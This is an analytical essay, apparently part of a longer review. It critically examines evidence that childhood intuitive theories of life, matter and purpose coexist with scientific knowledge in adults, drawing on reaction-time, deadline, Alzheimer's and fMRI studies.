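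The mismatch explains the biologists' results rather well. Teaching biology gives professors some practice in treating plants as living things, and their gap between plants and animals was smaller than the students'. They had no advantage over the students in denying that rivers are alive, which teaching biology gives them hardly any practice in doing. If practice shrinks the lag, a lag on unpractised statements may show only a lack of practice.

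Still, lack of practice doesn't explain very well why a Yale biology professor would hesitate to say that a plant is alive. The professors had known this since childhood. The explanation would only work if animals came up as examples of life much more often than plants, even in a biologist's work.

A better experiment would test many scientists on statements from their own and other fields, and compare each person's two lags. If the lag disappeared for physicists on mechanics but not on germs, practice would be the likely explanation. If it stayed about the same in both, the case for a surviving theory would be much stronger. Kozhevnikov and Hegarty's experiment did test physicists on physics, but it measured memory, not answer speed.

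### Are the words just unfamiliar together?

People have heard "tiger" and "alive" together more often than "mushroom" and "alive", and this alone may explain why they are quicker to agree that tigers are alive than that mushrooms are. If so, the lag comes from how people process language, and an adult could show it without having any theory of life.

Associations can mislead people. For example, most people accept that cows drink milk, although cows drink water. They have no intuitive theory that implies this, but they have encountered cows and milk together all their lives. In *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, Shtulman and Legare (2020) set out to measure how much of the difficulty with counterintuitive statements comes from such associations.

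They gave each of 134 undergraduates 400 statements about life and matter, drawn from a pool of 1,440. To measure association, they searched a database of millions of English-language books, journals, magazines and newspapers. For each statement, they calculated what share of the documents that mentioned its subject also contained the main word of its predicate. For example, the word "alive" appeared in 0.92% of the documents that mentioned tigers and 0.18% of those that mentioned tables.

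Shtulman and Legare used ratings to measure how well a thing fits the intuitive theory. After the main task, students used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate things they had not yet judged. For the statements about life, they rated whether each thing moves on its own, has goals and senses its surroundings. For the statements about matter, they rated whether it can be seen, felt and lifted. Crocodiles averaged 4.8 on the life scale, grass 2.8, fire 2.2 and tables 1.1.

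A high value on either measure should make it easier to accept a true statement and harder to reject a false one. The answers about life fit this pattern. All the students agreed that crocodiles are alive, taking 745 milliseconds on average, whereas 11% said petunias are not alive, and those who answered correctly took 1,064 milliseconds. Among the false statements, 23% of students accepted that fire is alive, but only 6% accepted that boulders are. Grass is an exception, because students who correctly called it alive answered slightly faster than those who correctly called tigers alive.

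Shtulman and Legare then correlated each measure with the students' accuracy and speed across statements, and squared the correlations to get the share of variation that each measure accounted for ($r^2$). Averaged across all the phrases, the theory ratings accounted for 35% of the variation in accuracy and 26% in speed, while word association accounted for 10% and 5%, respectively. Each measure kept nearly all of its predictive power when they controlled for the other, so the two seem to pick up different influences.

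The ratings still added a lot to the explanation of the lag after Shtulman and Legare controlled for word association, which is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that the lag is nothing but word association. The ratio of three to five is less secure because the comparison favours the ratings, as Shtulman and Legare partly acknowledge. The ratings came from the same students who judged the statements, but the documents came from many writers and periods and may be a poor guide to which words those students associate. The search also ignored word order, so it did not distinguish "the sun revolves around the earth" from its reverse.

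Some of the word counts were also tiny. Only 19 documents contained both "petunias" and "alive", and only 14 both "mittens" and "alive". A measure this noisy will correlate weakly with anything else, even if the thing it is meant to measure matters a great deal. The ratings were highly consistent by comparison.

The ratings may not measure a childhood theory. Students gave petunias an average of 3.6 for moving on their own and comets 3.1. A preschooler who thinks flowers are lifeless because they don't move would be unlikely to rate petunias higher. The students may have been thinking of flowers that open or turn towards the sun, or they may have been influenced by having learned that plants are alive. Either way, the life scale seems to measure how much a thing resembles an animal, and the matter scale seems to measure how much it resembles a solid object.

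Typicality could also explain the slower answers. Suppose an adult has no theory left over from childhood and decides whether something is alive partly by comparing it with a typical living thing. This adult will be quick to accept crocodiles as alive, slow to accept grass and slow to reject fire, and the ratings will predict all three. Someone who believes in coexistence could reply that animals are our typical living things because we once thought of life as animal life. That may be true, but then typicality and the surviving theory are hardly separate explanations, and we couldn't use any set of ratings to distinguish them.

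Typicality is a less natural explanation outside the domains of life and matter. People don't judge whether the earth revolves around the sun by how typical the earth is of things that revolve. They could still associate the earth with standing still, and the ten-domain studies didn't measure such associations. But explaining every domain without intuitive theories would require typicality for plants and gases, association for the sun and the earth, and an extra step of reasoning for fractions. Coexistence explains them all with one idea, which counts in its favour but doesn't prove it, because the slower answers may have different causes in different domains.

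Shtulman and Harrington argue that the lag comes from theories rather than isolated beliefs because it appears across so many concepts. They found slower answers for all five concepts in fractions, evolution and physiology, and for four of the five in every other domain. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statements came from earlier research into what people get wrong about each concept. One would therefore expect most concepts to show the effect even if the wrong ideas were unrelated. They also argue that scientists show the lag even though scientists' beliefs are surely not fragmented. But diSessa could answer that a physicist may have a coherent theory of motion and still keep a few old fragments.

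### Shaky knowledge and double meanings

Another possibility is that people learn counterintuitive facts less firmly, perhaps because an intuitive theory that has since disappeared interfered with their learning at school. Scientific American raises this explanation and cites evidence against it from the 2012 study, in which the participants with the highest overall accuracy, who presumably knew the science best, were especially slow on counterintuitive statements. If weak knowledge caused the lag, they should have been the fastest.

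The reply doesn't quite work, because people who stop to think about a difficult question tend to get it right. Careful students would be both slow and accurate on counterintuitive statements, however well they had learned the science. Shtulman and Legare also found that students who had taken more courses in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were faster on counterintuitive statements in both domains, which is closer to what we would expect if weak knowledge caused the delay. The correlations were only about 0.2, so coursework accounted for about 4% of the differences in speed between students, but they are in the direction that the 2012 result was supposed to rule out.

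Comparing statements across domains doesn't settle the question either. In the 2011 report, students were about equally accurate on intuitive statements about evolution (72%) and counterintuitive statements about physiology (71%), but they took longer over the intuitive ones (3.8 seconds, compared with 3.35). Statements can evidently be hard without contradicting an intuition, and differences between domains can be larger than the lag for counterintuitive statements.

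A fairer test would compare "cold pennies are denser than hot pennies" with a statement that people find equally hard but have no intuition about, such as "copper is denser than zinc". Shaky knowledge would become a less likely explanation for the slow answers only if people took longer to judge the statement about pennies.

People may also hesitate because a question has two reasonable meanings. "Air has weight" is true in the physicist's sense but odd in the everyday sense, in which weight is how heavy a thing feels. A participant who knows both senses might spend the extra time working out which one the experimenter means. Shtulman and Legare reply that scientists show the lag too, despite using the scientific sense all their lives, and that people remain slower even after a lesson that tells them which sense to use. Their first reply is weak, since scientists know both meanings as well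 as anyone. The second is better, because someone who has just heard how a physicist uses "weight" has little reason to wonder what the question means.

Even if this explanation is right, much of the coexistence claim is still true. An adult who has to choose between two senses of "weight" still has the sense that Carey found in schoolchildren, in which half a grain of rice weighs nothing. But the adult may have no inclination to believe that air is weightless. This kind of coexistence would be real but fairly harmless, because the person knows that the two senses differ and can choose between them.

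Time pressure might show whether the old answer has any influence of its own, but it can also change what people rely on. Shtulman and Legare describe an experiment in which Bright and Feeney asked people to judge arguments such as "mice have this disease, therefore squirrels have it". People's judgments depended more on whether the two animals belonged to the same biological group when they had time to think, and more on how strongly they associated the animals with each other when they were rushed. Word association explained little of the lag in students who weren't rushed, but it might explain more of the mistakes people make under time pressure.

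## Judgments under a deadline and in Alzheimer's disease

The students who judged Shtulman and Valcarcel's 200 statements had no deadline, so if two answers came to mind, they usually had time to choose between them. Researchers can test whether the childhood theory survives by studying people who are less able to make that choice, either for a few seconds because of a deadline or permanently because of Alzheimer's disease, which gradually destroys memory and reasoning. If the childhood theory coexists with the later one, people in either situation should give more childhood answers.

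This reasoning assumes that the childhood answer comes to mind easily, that rejecting it takes time or effort, and that the deadline or the disease mainly interferes with rejecting it. But a hurried adult may also skim, guess or agree with whatever sounds sensible, and a patient may have lost the scientific knowledge altogether.

### Purposes under a deadline

Most of the deadline experiments use teleological explanations, which explain something by its purpose. Such explanations are fine for pens, which exist for writing, and for wings, which birds have because flying helped their ancestors survive. "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" doesn't work, because oxygen is a by-product of photosynthesis. Young children don't make this distinction. *Teleological Explanation in Alzheimer's Disease* (Lombrozo and Zaitchik, 2006) notes that they claim mountains are for climbing as well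 as pens are for writing.

To find out whether adults keep this habit, Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The Human Function Compunction*, asked undergraduates to judge explanations as good or bad. Some students had no time limit, while others saw each statement for either 5 or 3.2 seconds. The hurried students accepted more unwarranted purpose-based explanations, such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". They made no more mistakes than the others on control statements, such as "hills form because floodwater freezes", which suggests that haste hadn't simply made them careless.

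The deadline was not very strict, however. Roberts, Handley and Polito point out in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?* (2022) that the statements appeared on an overhead screen while the students ticked boxes on paper. A student could keep thinking after the statement had gone, so the good scores on the control statements are less impressive.

In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) tested physicists, chemists and geologists from top-ranked American universities. This time a computer enforced the limit of 3.2 seconds. The scientists accepted more unwarranted explanations when they had to hurry, as did undergraduates and other adults the scientists' age. Roberts and colleagues give the average difference between hurried and unhurried participants as 14 percentage points on the teleological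 statements and 3 points on the controls.

The scientists accepted fewer of these explanations overall than the students and the other adults did, but in a second study they did no better than humanities scholars. Long education therefore seems to make people more sceptical of purposes in nature, but a scientific career doesn't seem to add to this. This counts against the idea that learning how rivers and sunlight work removes the purpose-based explanation, because a physicist has learned much more of this than a historian. The results would make more sense if higher education taught people to distrust neat explanations in general, or if people who already distrusted them were more likely to become academics.

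Still, the scientists had little chance to use their training on this test. Many of the sentences in this line of research are about finches, lemurs, ferns and germs, and a geologist may know no more than a historian about why earthworms tunnel. The same limitation applies to the science professors in Shtulman and Harrington's study.

### Chinese students and a two-second limit

Western adults might accept purposes in nature because they grew up among people who believe that a god designed it. To test this, Rottman, Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Mandarin with 105 students from two Beijing universities (*Cultural influences on the teleological stance*). The students' belief in gods was low, averaging 1.81 on a scale from 1 to 5. The hurried group had 5.3 seconds per sentence, which pilot tests had shown was just enough time to read it and respond.

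Hurrying increased the students' acceptance of unwarranted teleological statements by 14 percentage points and their errors on control statements by 6. The difference between these increases was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.041$, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Belief in gods did not predict how many teleological statements a student accepted, but students who knew more biology or earth science accepted fewer (correlations of −0.35 and −0.30). The Chinese students also accepted clearly fewer than American undergraduates had in the 2013 study. Culture and schooling may change how often people accept purpose-based explanations of nature, but the effect of hurrying does not seem to require a religious upbringing.

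In the newest replication, *Means to an end*, Davenport and Coley (2025) used a much shorter limit. They gave 157 American psychology students nine teleological misconceptions among 21 control sentences. In half of the conditions, students had to answer within 2 seconds, and in the other half they had to wait 10 seconds before answering. The hurried students accepted 5.86 of the nine misconceptions on average, and the delayed students accepted 4.52. The difference is sizeable, but no group answered at its own pace, so the long wait may have contributed as much as the hurry. Davenport and Coley also give no scores for the control sentences in their results.

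Students who read a short text before the test about teleology and where it is and isn't appropriate accepted fewer misconceptions than students who read an unrelated text (4.66 against 5.55). Davenport and Coley had expected the opposite, because the text was meant to encourage students to think in terms of purposes. They suspect that it worked as a warning instead. If a warning helps people catch an intuitive answer before they give it, it should help mostly those who have time to do so. The analysis showed no reliable sign of this, though 157 students in four groups may be too few to detect it.

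The effect of hurrying does not always appear. Rottman and colleagues mention an unpublished failure to replicate it, and Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment by Liquin and Lombrozo (2018) as an exception. But enough teams in the United States, Ireland and China have found it that it is probably real. It is less clear that the effect has anything to do with purposes.

### Guessing and agreeing

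Random guessing can't explain the 2025 result. Someone who guesses will accept 4.5 of nine statements on average, so guessing would have brought the hurried students closer to the delayed students' score of 4.52. But people tend to say yes more often when their minds are occupied, and this could explain the result, because someone who says yes more often will accept more misconceptions even without any view about purposes.

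Shtulman and Valcarcel's mix of true and false counterintuitive statements partly guards against this problem. The teleological test statements, however, are all false, so a bias towards purposes and a bias towards saying "true" lead to the same answers. One remedy would be to add true statements that someone with a bias towards purposes would want to reject, such as "trees would produce oxygen even if no animal needed it".

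The control statements don't solve the problem either if researchers average the true ones with the false ones. Rottman and colleagues began with 30 true and 40 false control statements and reported the errors on all of them together. Suppose that hurrying made their students 14 percentage points more likely to accept any false statement, whether or not it mentioned a purpose, and had no effect on the true ones. Errors on the controls as a whole would then rise by

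$$14 \times \frac{40}{70} = 8 \text{ points.}$$

The actual rise was 6 points. A general tendency to agree could therefore explain most of the gap between 14 and 6, although the exact figure depends on which control statements remained after Rottman and colleagues dropped eight for ambiguous translations. The same tendency would explain less of the 2013 result, where errors on the controls rose by only 3 points.

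Percentage points can also be misleading when two kinds of statement start from very different levels. Suppose a deadline raises errors on control statements from 3% to 6%, and acceptance of teleological statements from 40% to 54%. The second rise is much larger in points, but the odds of an error on a control statement double, while the odds of accepting a teleological statement rise by about three quarters. Roberts and colleagues make a related argument about effect sizes, which divide the difference between two groups by the spread of the scores. People's scores vary more on the teleological statements, so the larger difference in points need not be a larger effect.

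Roberts and colleagues ran two large online studies to test whether time pressure increases teleological thinking or just agreement in general. Their materials included 28 teleological test statements and 35 false controls, such as "pebbles have rounded edges because they are little" and "houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark". They found that increased acceptance of the false controls could account for the effect of time pressure. Nobody thinks adults secretly believe doorbells exist to make dogs bark, so it is hard to see why a similar rise in agreement with the statement about trees should reveal a secret belief.

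A bias towards purposes might also make people accept the doorbell sentence, which gives a purpose, but this would not apply to most of the false controls, since 25 of the 35 mention causes instead. A stronger objection is that the first study's results may not apply to professional scientists, because it excluded anyone with more than an undergraduate degree. Scientists know much more about why pebbles are round and may be harder to rush into accepting nonsense, but the 2013 study could not show this without reporting true and false controls separately.

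### Who finishes in time

Deadline experiments usually discard people who miss too many deadlines or get too many control statements wrong, which can undo the random assignment that makes the hurried and unhurried groups comparable. In *Teleology and the intentions of supernatural agents*, Roberts, Wastell and Polito assigned 138 students to the two groups in a 3:2 ratio, which would put roughly 83 in the hurried group and 55 in the unhurried one. Only 34 of the hurried students met the criteria for inclusion, compared with 54 of the unhurried ones.

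The students who remain in the hurried group may be unusual. People who like to reflect before answering accept fewer teleological explanations, and they may also miss more deadlines. Discarding them would make the hurried group look more teleological even if hurrying changed nobody's answers. But people who are good at checking their first impressions may also work fast, and then discarding slower people would hide part of a real effect. In Roberts and colleagues' 2022 studies, the people included did differ systematically between the two conditions, so a simple comparison is unreliable.

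Two studies also failed to support the proposed mechanism. If people have to hold back a teleological answer, those who are better at holding back answers should accept fewer teleological explanations. Rottman and colleagues measured this ability with the Stroop task, in which people see colour words printed in a different colour and have to name the ink colour. Students' performance was unrelated to how many teleological explanations they accepted ($r = 0.06$). Roberts and colleagues found no support for the assumption that accepting these explanations is effortless and rejecting them takes effort.

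The Stroop result doesn't rule out a hidden belief in purposes, because the ability to ignore a printed word may have little to do with the ability to doubt an explanation. But without evidence for the mechanism, the case for that belief depends on the shift in answers, which haste can cause in other ways. The scientists' results show that expertise doesn't protect people from the effect of a deadline, but they don't show whether the hurried answers come from childhood.

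### What patients with Alzheimer's disease count as alive

Patients with Alzheimer's disease can take as long as they like and still give childlike answers. Zaitchik and Solomon, in *Animist thinking in the elderly and in patients with Alzheimer’s disease*, read out the names of 20 things and asked whether each was alive. Four were animals, two were plants, six were natural phenomena such as the sun and mountains, and eight were artefacts such as cars and pencils. The participants were 24 patients with an average age of 81, 20 healthy older adults with an average age of 74 and 20 young adults. Zaitchik and Solomon called anyone who attributed life to a lifeless thing an animist:

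| Group | Judged no lifeless thing alive | Judged at least one natural phenomenon alive, but no artefact | Judged at least one natural phenomenon and one artefact alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Healthy older adults | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Patients | 29% | 21% | 50% |

The last figure may be too high. Zaitchik and Solomon also report results by severity of disease, and those percentages imply that nine patients, or 38%, attributed life to artefacts. Either way, no healthy participant of any age made this mistake.

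The categories exaggerate how confused the patients were. One "yes" to a lifeless thing was enough to make someone an animist, and the list contained 14 lifeless things. A patient who said yes by accident 5% of the time would have about an even chance of ending up in one of the animist groups:

$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$$

The things that patients called alive are therefore better evidence than the number of animists. Random yes answers would have been spread about evenly across the lifeless things, but 63% of patients said that fire is alive, 46% the sun and 21% a mountain. For artefacts, the figures were 33% for an aeroplane and only 4% for a table. Nobody denied that any of the four animals was alive. The patients were clearly more likely to call a lifeless thing alive if it moves or does something, as young children are.

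Movement doesn't explain all of the answers, though. More patients attributed life to lamps (29%) than to bicycles (12%). Zaitchik and Solomon count giving light as an activity, which is reasonable but makes the rule rather loose. A patient who applied the preschooler's rule consistently would also have called every active thing on the list alive, and no animist did.

Zaitchik and Solomon tested the other half of the childhood theory, that plants are not alive, less thoroughly. They asked about a flower and a tree but did not use the answers to sort people into groups. Their evidence about plants comes from an interview question that asked people to name some living things. Three quarters of the healthy adults in both age groups mentioned plants, compared with a quarter of the patients. But patients may have left plants out because failing memory shortened their lists, rather than because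 they thought plants were lifeless.

The interview also asked what it means to be alive. Nearly all the healthy adults mentioned something biological, such as eating or growing. So did seven of the nine patients with the mildest symptoms, but only three of the other 15. About half of the healthy older adults mentioned movement or activity, as did about half of each patient group. Patients seemed to lose the biological understanding of life as the disease progressed, but they still associated life with movement.

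### Purposes in Alzheimer's disease

Lombrozo suspected that children's preference for explaining things by their purpose never goes away and that later knowledge of how things work merely covers it up. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Mind of a Creationist*, she chose to study patients with Alzheimer's disease because dementia should weaken that knowledge. In a 2007 study, Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik found that patients, unlike healthy adults, systematically preferred explanations by purpose, even for things that have no purpose.

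This result doesn't depend on a deadline, so it avoids the problem of too little reading time. But a patient's preference for explanations that cite a purpose could have a simpler cause than an old belief resurfacing. To understand how the water cycle explains rain, a patient has to know how evaporation, clouds and condensation fit together, and may no longer remember. To understand "It rains so that plants can drink", a patient only needs to know that plants need water. Patients may choose the second explanation because it's the only one that still makes sense to them.

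Rottman and colleagues cite research by Casler and Kelemen, who found a broad preference for explanations based on purpose among Roma adults who had never had formal education. These adults had never learned a scientific explanation, and lacking one was apparently enough to make purposes attractive to them. It could have the same effect on a patient who has lost one. This would still mean that people find purposes appealing throughout life, but it would not mean that the patient had kept a particular set of beliefs from childhood.

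### A surviving theory or a rebuilt one

The patients' answers were not random, which seems to favour coexistence, but they could have given the same answers without having kept the childhood theory. A patient who has forgotten the biology they learned might judge by movement, much as a hurried adult might. They would still know that people and animals are alive, so when asked whether fire is alive, they might notice that it moves and does things, as animals do, and say yes.

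A preschooler presumably builds the theory from much the same evidence. Animals are the most obvious living things at any age, and movement is their most obvious feature. We would therefore expect childlike answers from anyone who has only a child's evidence left, whether or not the old theory is still stored.

Zaitchik and Solomon note that the patients' answers resemble stages that the psychologists Laurendeau and Pinard found in children. The youngest children attribute life to anything active, including aeroplanes. Slightly older ones attribute it only to things that move by themselves, such as the sun. Many of the patients resembled the youngest children, while the healthy older adults who made mistakes resembled the slightly older ones. Rebuilding explains this order at least as well as the idea that the disease uncovers one childhood theory after another, because a person who has lost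 more knowledge has fewer reasons to exclude things. The uncovering idea would also require adults to store each stage separately.

Zaitchik and Solomon's explanation is somewhere between survival and rebuilding. They think babies are born disposed to see things that move by themselves as agents, which act towards goals. When children learn the word "alive", they first attach it to agency. Later they build a theory of biology, which changes what the word means to them, but the first link remains and they fall back on it when the biology is unavailable. Zaitchik and Solomon call this speculation, and they deny that the patients are just like children, since patients know many more facts about living things.

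On this account, an association between a word and a way of seeing survives from early childhood, and healthy adults need that way of seeing in any case to recognise animals and people. Such an association is less than a theory, so this is a weaker claim than Shtulman and Lombrozo's, which is that adults keep a whole network of causal beliefs. Supporting the stronger claim would require evidence that patients reason from the old theory as well as name the things it covers. For example, a patient who thinks the sun is alive might explain what it does by what it wants.

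Testing the same patients twice would also help distinguish a stored theory from improvisation. Someone relying on a stored theory should give much the same answers a week later, whereas someone who improvises may say fire is alive one week and deny it the next. Changing answers would not rule out a stored theory, because the disease makes people inconsistent in general. But if a patient's answers about the sun stayed the same while their other answers varied, that would be hard to explain as improvisation.

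### Healthy older adults

The healthy older adults in Zaitchik and Solomon's study had no diagnosed decline and averaged almost 16 years of education, yet 30% of them attributed life to at least one natural phenomenon. This is only six people, but Zaitchik and Solomon cite an earlier comparison of several age groups by McDonald and Stuart-Hamilton, in which only people in their seventies had a clearly different idea of what is alive.

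These six people may be better evidence for coexistence than the patients are, because most of them still knew what living things do. Eighteen of the 20 healthy older adults mentioned biological properties, such as eating or growing, when they explained what it means to be alive, so at least four of the six animists must have done so. They had as much time as they wanted and still said that something like the sun or the wind is alive, which losing the later theory doesn't explain very well. But they may have been using the word loosely, as people do when they talk about a live fire, and we can't tell from the study how seriously they meant it.

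A common explanation is that ageing weakens inhibition, the ability to hold back one response in order to give another. Hasher and Zacks proposed such a decline in 1988. If they were right, older people might know that the sun is lifeless but find the childhood answer harder to hold back. This could also help explain the longer lags of Shtulman and Harrington's older adults.

The evidence for a general decline with age is poor. A pooled analysis of 176 studies found evidence against a decline on several standard tests, including the Stroop task. Older people are slower at these tasks, but mostly because they are slower in general. For example, suppose a young person takes 0.7 seconds on an easy item and 1 second on a conflicting one. An older person who takes 1.5 times as long on both will need 1.05 and 1.5 seconds. The difference grows from 0.3 to 0.45 seconds even though the older person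 is no worse at dealing with the conflict.

The analysis did find a decline on two tests that require people to stop themselves from pressing a key. Psychologists use these tests to measure how well someone can suppress a dominant response, so they may be the closest match to suppressing "yes, the sun is alive". But the tests require people to stop within a fraction of a second, and the older adults who were asked about the sun weren't rushed.

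## Brain scans and attempts to remove the conflict

The coexistence view holds that an adult who correctly says a mushroom is alive must first hold back the childhood answer. Slow answers and hurried mistakes are compatible with this, but they don't show that people are holding back that answer. Some researchers have looked for more direct evidence by scanning people's brains while they judge counterintuitive statements. Others have tried to remove the conflict by teaching people the relevant science minutes before a test.

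### Falling balls and light bulbs

Most of the scanning studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Because the whole brain is always active, researchers give people two kinds of task and subtract the activity during one from that during the other. If the tasks differ only in whether people have to suppress an intuition, the difference should show which regions suppress it.

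Kevin Dunbar and colleagues did one of the first such experiments. According to Time's *Brilliant*, advanced physics students and students who knew little physics watched two films in a scanner, each showing two balls of apparently different mass falling to the ground. In the Newtonian film the balls landed together, and in the naive film the larger one landed first. Time reports that both groups recognised the naive scenario. This might mean that the physics students still had the naive idea, but they could also have recognised it as the mistake that physics teachers warn about.

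Dunbar's team was particularly interested in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that often becomes active when something conflicts with a person's expectations. It responded more to the naive film in the physics students and more to the Newtonian film in the other students. Learning physics had evidently changed what the students expected to see. But this result fits replacement as well as coexistence, because a student who had lost the naive idea would also find the naive film odd. Signs of conflict in physics students watching the Newtonian film would have been better evidence that the old idea survived.

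Two later teams compared physics students with humanities students. Steve Masson and colleagues showed them diagrams of simple circuits, some of which fit the common misconception that a single wire from a battery is enough to light a bulb. Lorie-Marlène Brault Foisy and colleagues used films of falling balls again. In both studies, the physics students had more activity in the inferior and middle frontal gyri, two folds at the side of the frontal lobes. In the circuit study, they also had more in the anterior cingulate and the angular gyrus. The inferior and middle frontal gyri tend to be active when people stop themselves from doing something, so both teams took the activity as a sign that physics students still have the misconceptions and suppress them.

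The accuracy scores make these comparisons harder to interpret. *Neural and Cognitive Underpinnings of Counterintuitive Science and Maths Reasoning in Adolescence* (Dumontheil, Brookman-Byrne and colleagues, 2022) lists them for both studies. The physics students were right at least 93% of the time. The humanities students were right only 2% to 4% of the time, and they did just as badly on the comparison trials, where the misconception was not supposed to cause errors. Guessing would have given much higher scores, so the comparison trials must have contradicted the misconception too.

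In the falling-ball study, someone who believes that heavy balls fall faster will accept the naive film and reject the Newtonian one. If physics students have to hold back this belief, they have to do so for both films, so subtracting the brain activity for one film from that for the other removes much of the activity the researchers were looking for. The physics students can still be compared with the humanities students, but the two groups differed in more than suppression. The physics students could work out an answer from what they knew about gravity, whereas the humanities students only had to check each film against a firm expectation.

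### Physicists judging physics

The science professors in Shtulman and Harrington's study mostly judged statements from outside their own fields, so their slow answers might have been due only to a lack of practice. In *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021) tested physicists both inside and outside their field. While being scanned, 25 people with doctorates in physics, most of them university professors, judged 64 statements about physics and 64 about biology. Half of the statements in each field were counterintuitive. The physicists had up to ten seconds for each statement.

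| | Intuitive statements | Counterintuitive statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, correct answers | 96.3% | 80.6% | 15.7 points |
| Physics, response time | 3.54 s | 4.18 s | 0.64 s |
| Biology, correct answers | 89.6% | 76.4% | 13.2 points |
| Biology, response time | 3.18 s | 3.46 s | 0.27 s |

If the lag came only from a lack of practice, it should have been shorter in physics than in biology, but it was more than twice as long. This seriously weakens the practice explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the team matched the length of the intuitive and counterintuitive statements within each field but not between fields.

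The physicists also got almost a fifth of the counterintuitive physics statements wrong, which is surprising because the sentences were simple enough for a twelve-year-old to read. Chemistry professors did even worse in a similar study by Potvin and colleagues, with 71% correct on counterintuitive statements about chemistry. Professors are unlikely to be this ignorant of the basics of their own subjects. They may have slipped under pressure, as the coexistence view predicts, or read some of the statements differently from the people who wrote them.

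Experts know the exceptions to simple rules. For example, a heavy ball lands slightly before a light one of the same size when they fall through air. A physicist who wonders whether to take the air into account will answer slowly and sometimes "wrongly", and a biology statement is less likely to cause a physicist this trouble. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues suspect that the lag was longer in physics because experts reason more about the concepts. If so, at least part of the lag comes from what the physicists had learned rather than from what they believed as children.

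The scans showed more activity for counterintuitive statements in the left inferior frontal gyrus, the superior frontal gyrus and the anterior cingulate when the team analysed both fields together. For physics alone, they found it in the left inferior frontal gyrus, both middle frontal gyri and several other areas, but only with a lenient statistical threshold. An fMRI analysis divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and tests each one separately. With 50,000 voxels and a threshold of $p < 0.005$, chance alone would produce about

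$$50{,}000 \times 0.005 = 250$$

false positives. The team guarded against this by ignoring clusters of fewer than 11 voxels. The frontal clusters were several times larger than that, so they are probably not all accidents, but the result for physics is less secure than the result for both fields together. Most of the earlier studies also found no frontal activity that survived a strict correction for the number of tests.

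Allaire-Duquette and colleagues had expected the anterior cingulate to respond to counterintuitive statements in both fields, but it did so only in biology. They suggest that the physicists suppressed naive ideas in both fields but were less sure of their answers in biology. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and it leaves the longer lag in physics unexplained. If that lag came from a stronger conflict between two answers, a region that detects conflict should have been more active in physics than in biology.

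### Does frontal activity show suppression?

Inferring a mental process from an active brain region is called reverse inference, and it is only as good as the link between the two. Suppose a region is active in 80% of the tasks that require people to suppress something and in 60% of the difficult tasks that don't. If we initially think that a new task is equally likely to be of either kind, and then find that the region is active, the probability that the task requires suppression is

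$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.57.$$

These numbers are made up, but the frontal regions do take part in many kinds of difficult thinking. Dumontheil and colleagues cite a review by Criaud and Boulinguez of tasks in which people have to refrain from pressing a button. Criaud and Boulinguez attribute most of the frontal activity in the harder versions of these tasks to attention and working memory (keeping information in mind), rather than to refraining. Slow answers can also increase the signal even if a person is not suppressing anything, because someone who thinks about a statement for an extra 0.6 seconds uses the regions involved in thinking for that much longer.

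Suppression may not be a separate process. Dumontheil and colleagues discuss another account, in which the frontal lobes keep a person's goal in mind and strengthen whatever is relevant to it, so that competing responses lose out. A physicist might then answer correctly because the scientific answer received more support, without suppressing the naive one. Two answers would still have competed, so this account is compatible with coexistence. But proving coexistence would then be a different task from finding a "suppression region".

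Dumontheil and colleagues tested the usual interpretation by having 34 adolescents aged 11 to 15 judge 96 statements about science and maths and also do ordinary inhibition tasks in the scanner. In one inhibition task, they had to press a button for some coloured squares and not for others. In the harder version, the right response also depended on the colour of the previous square. The other was a numerical Stroop task, in which they had to say how many digits were on the screen while ignoring what the digits were, so the right answer to "3 3" was two.

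Counterintuitive statements increased activity in six main areas, four frontal and two parietal (towards the top and back of the brain). Most of these overlapped at least partly with areas active during the harder button task or the Stroop task. Researchers might well have concluded from this overlap alone that the adolescents were suppressing their intuitions.

But two tasks can increase an area's average activity while involving different groups of cells within it. The researchers therefore checked whether the voxels that responded most in one task also responded most in another. In the four frontal areas, the pattern of responses to counterintuitive statements did not reliably match the pattern for either inhibition task. The only match was in the right parietal area. It was weak, and the match with the button task was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

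Noisy data could explain a mismatch like this, especially since the statements covered so many topics. However, the patterns for science and maths matched each other in two of the frontal areas, so the data there were good enough to show some similarities. The patterns for the two inhibition tasks also matched each other well. The most natural interpretation is that the adolescents used their frontal lobes for something that counterintuitive science and maths have in common, other than the kind of inhibition these two tasks require.

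The comparison of correct and incorrect answers also gives little support to the idea that frontal regions suppress the intuitive answer. If they did, one might expect them to be more active when people successfully reject it, but Dumontheil and colleagues found a difference only in two parietal areas. Activity in these areas matched the patterns for both inhibition tasks, but the researchers think it reflects attention and the handling of spatial information, since people also use these areas in many tasks that involve no inhibition. Their analysis accounted for how long each answer took, so slow answers alone are less likely to explain the activity.

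The study is a limited test of what experts do. The adolescents were right on only 60% of the counterintuitive statements, so many of them may not have known the science, and someone who doesn't know the scientific answer has no reason to suppress the intuitive one. The brain may also suppress different things in different ways. Ignoring a misleading digit may not involve the same cells as ignoring the idea that air is weightless. In that case, the experiment would show that people don't use a general-purpose mechanism for suppressing ideas, but they might still use a more specialised one.

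### Other evidence for suppression

Studies of behaviour are mixed too. Brookman-Byrne, Mareschal and colleagues (2018), in *Inhibitory control and counterintuitive science and maths reasoning in adolescence*, gave similar tasks to 90 adolescents outside a scanner. Those who did better on the Stroop task were more accurate on counterintuitive problems, and those who were better at refraining from pressing a button took longer to answer them. These links remained when the team controlled for general ability and for performance on ordinary science and maths problems. Neither link appeared in the scanning study, which the same four researchers also worked on. Of the abilities measured there, only vocabulary predicted who did better on counterintuitive statements in particular. The scanning study had a smaller sample and an easier button task, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but the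 effect can't be large.

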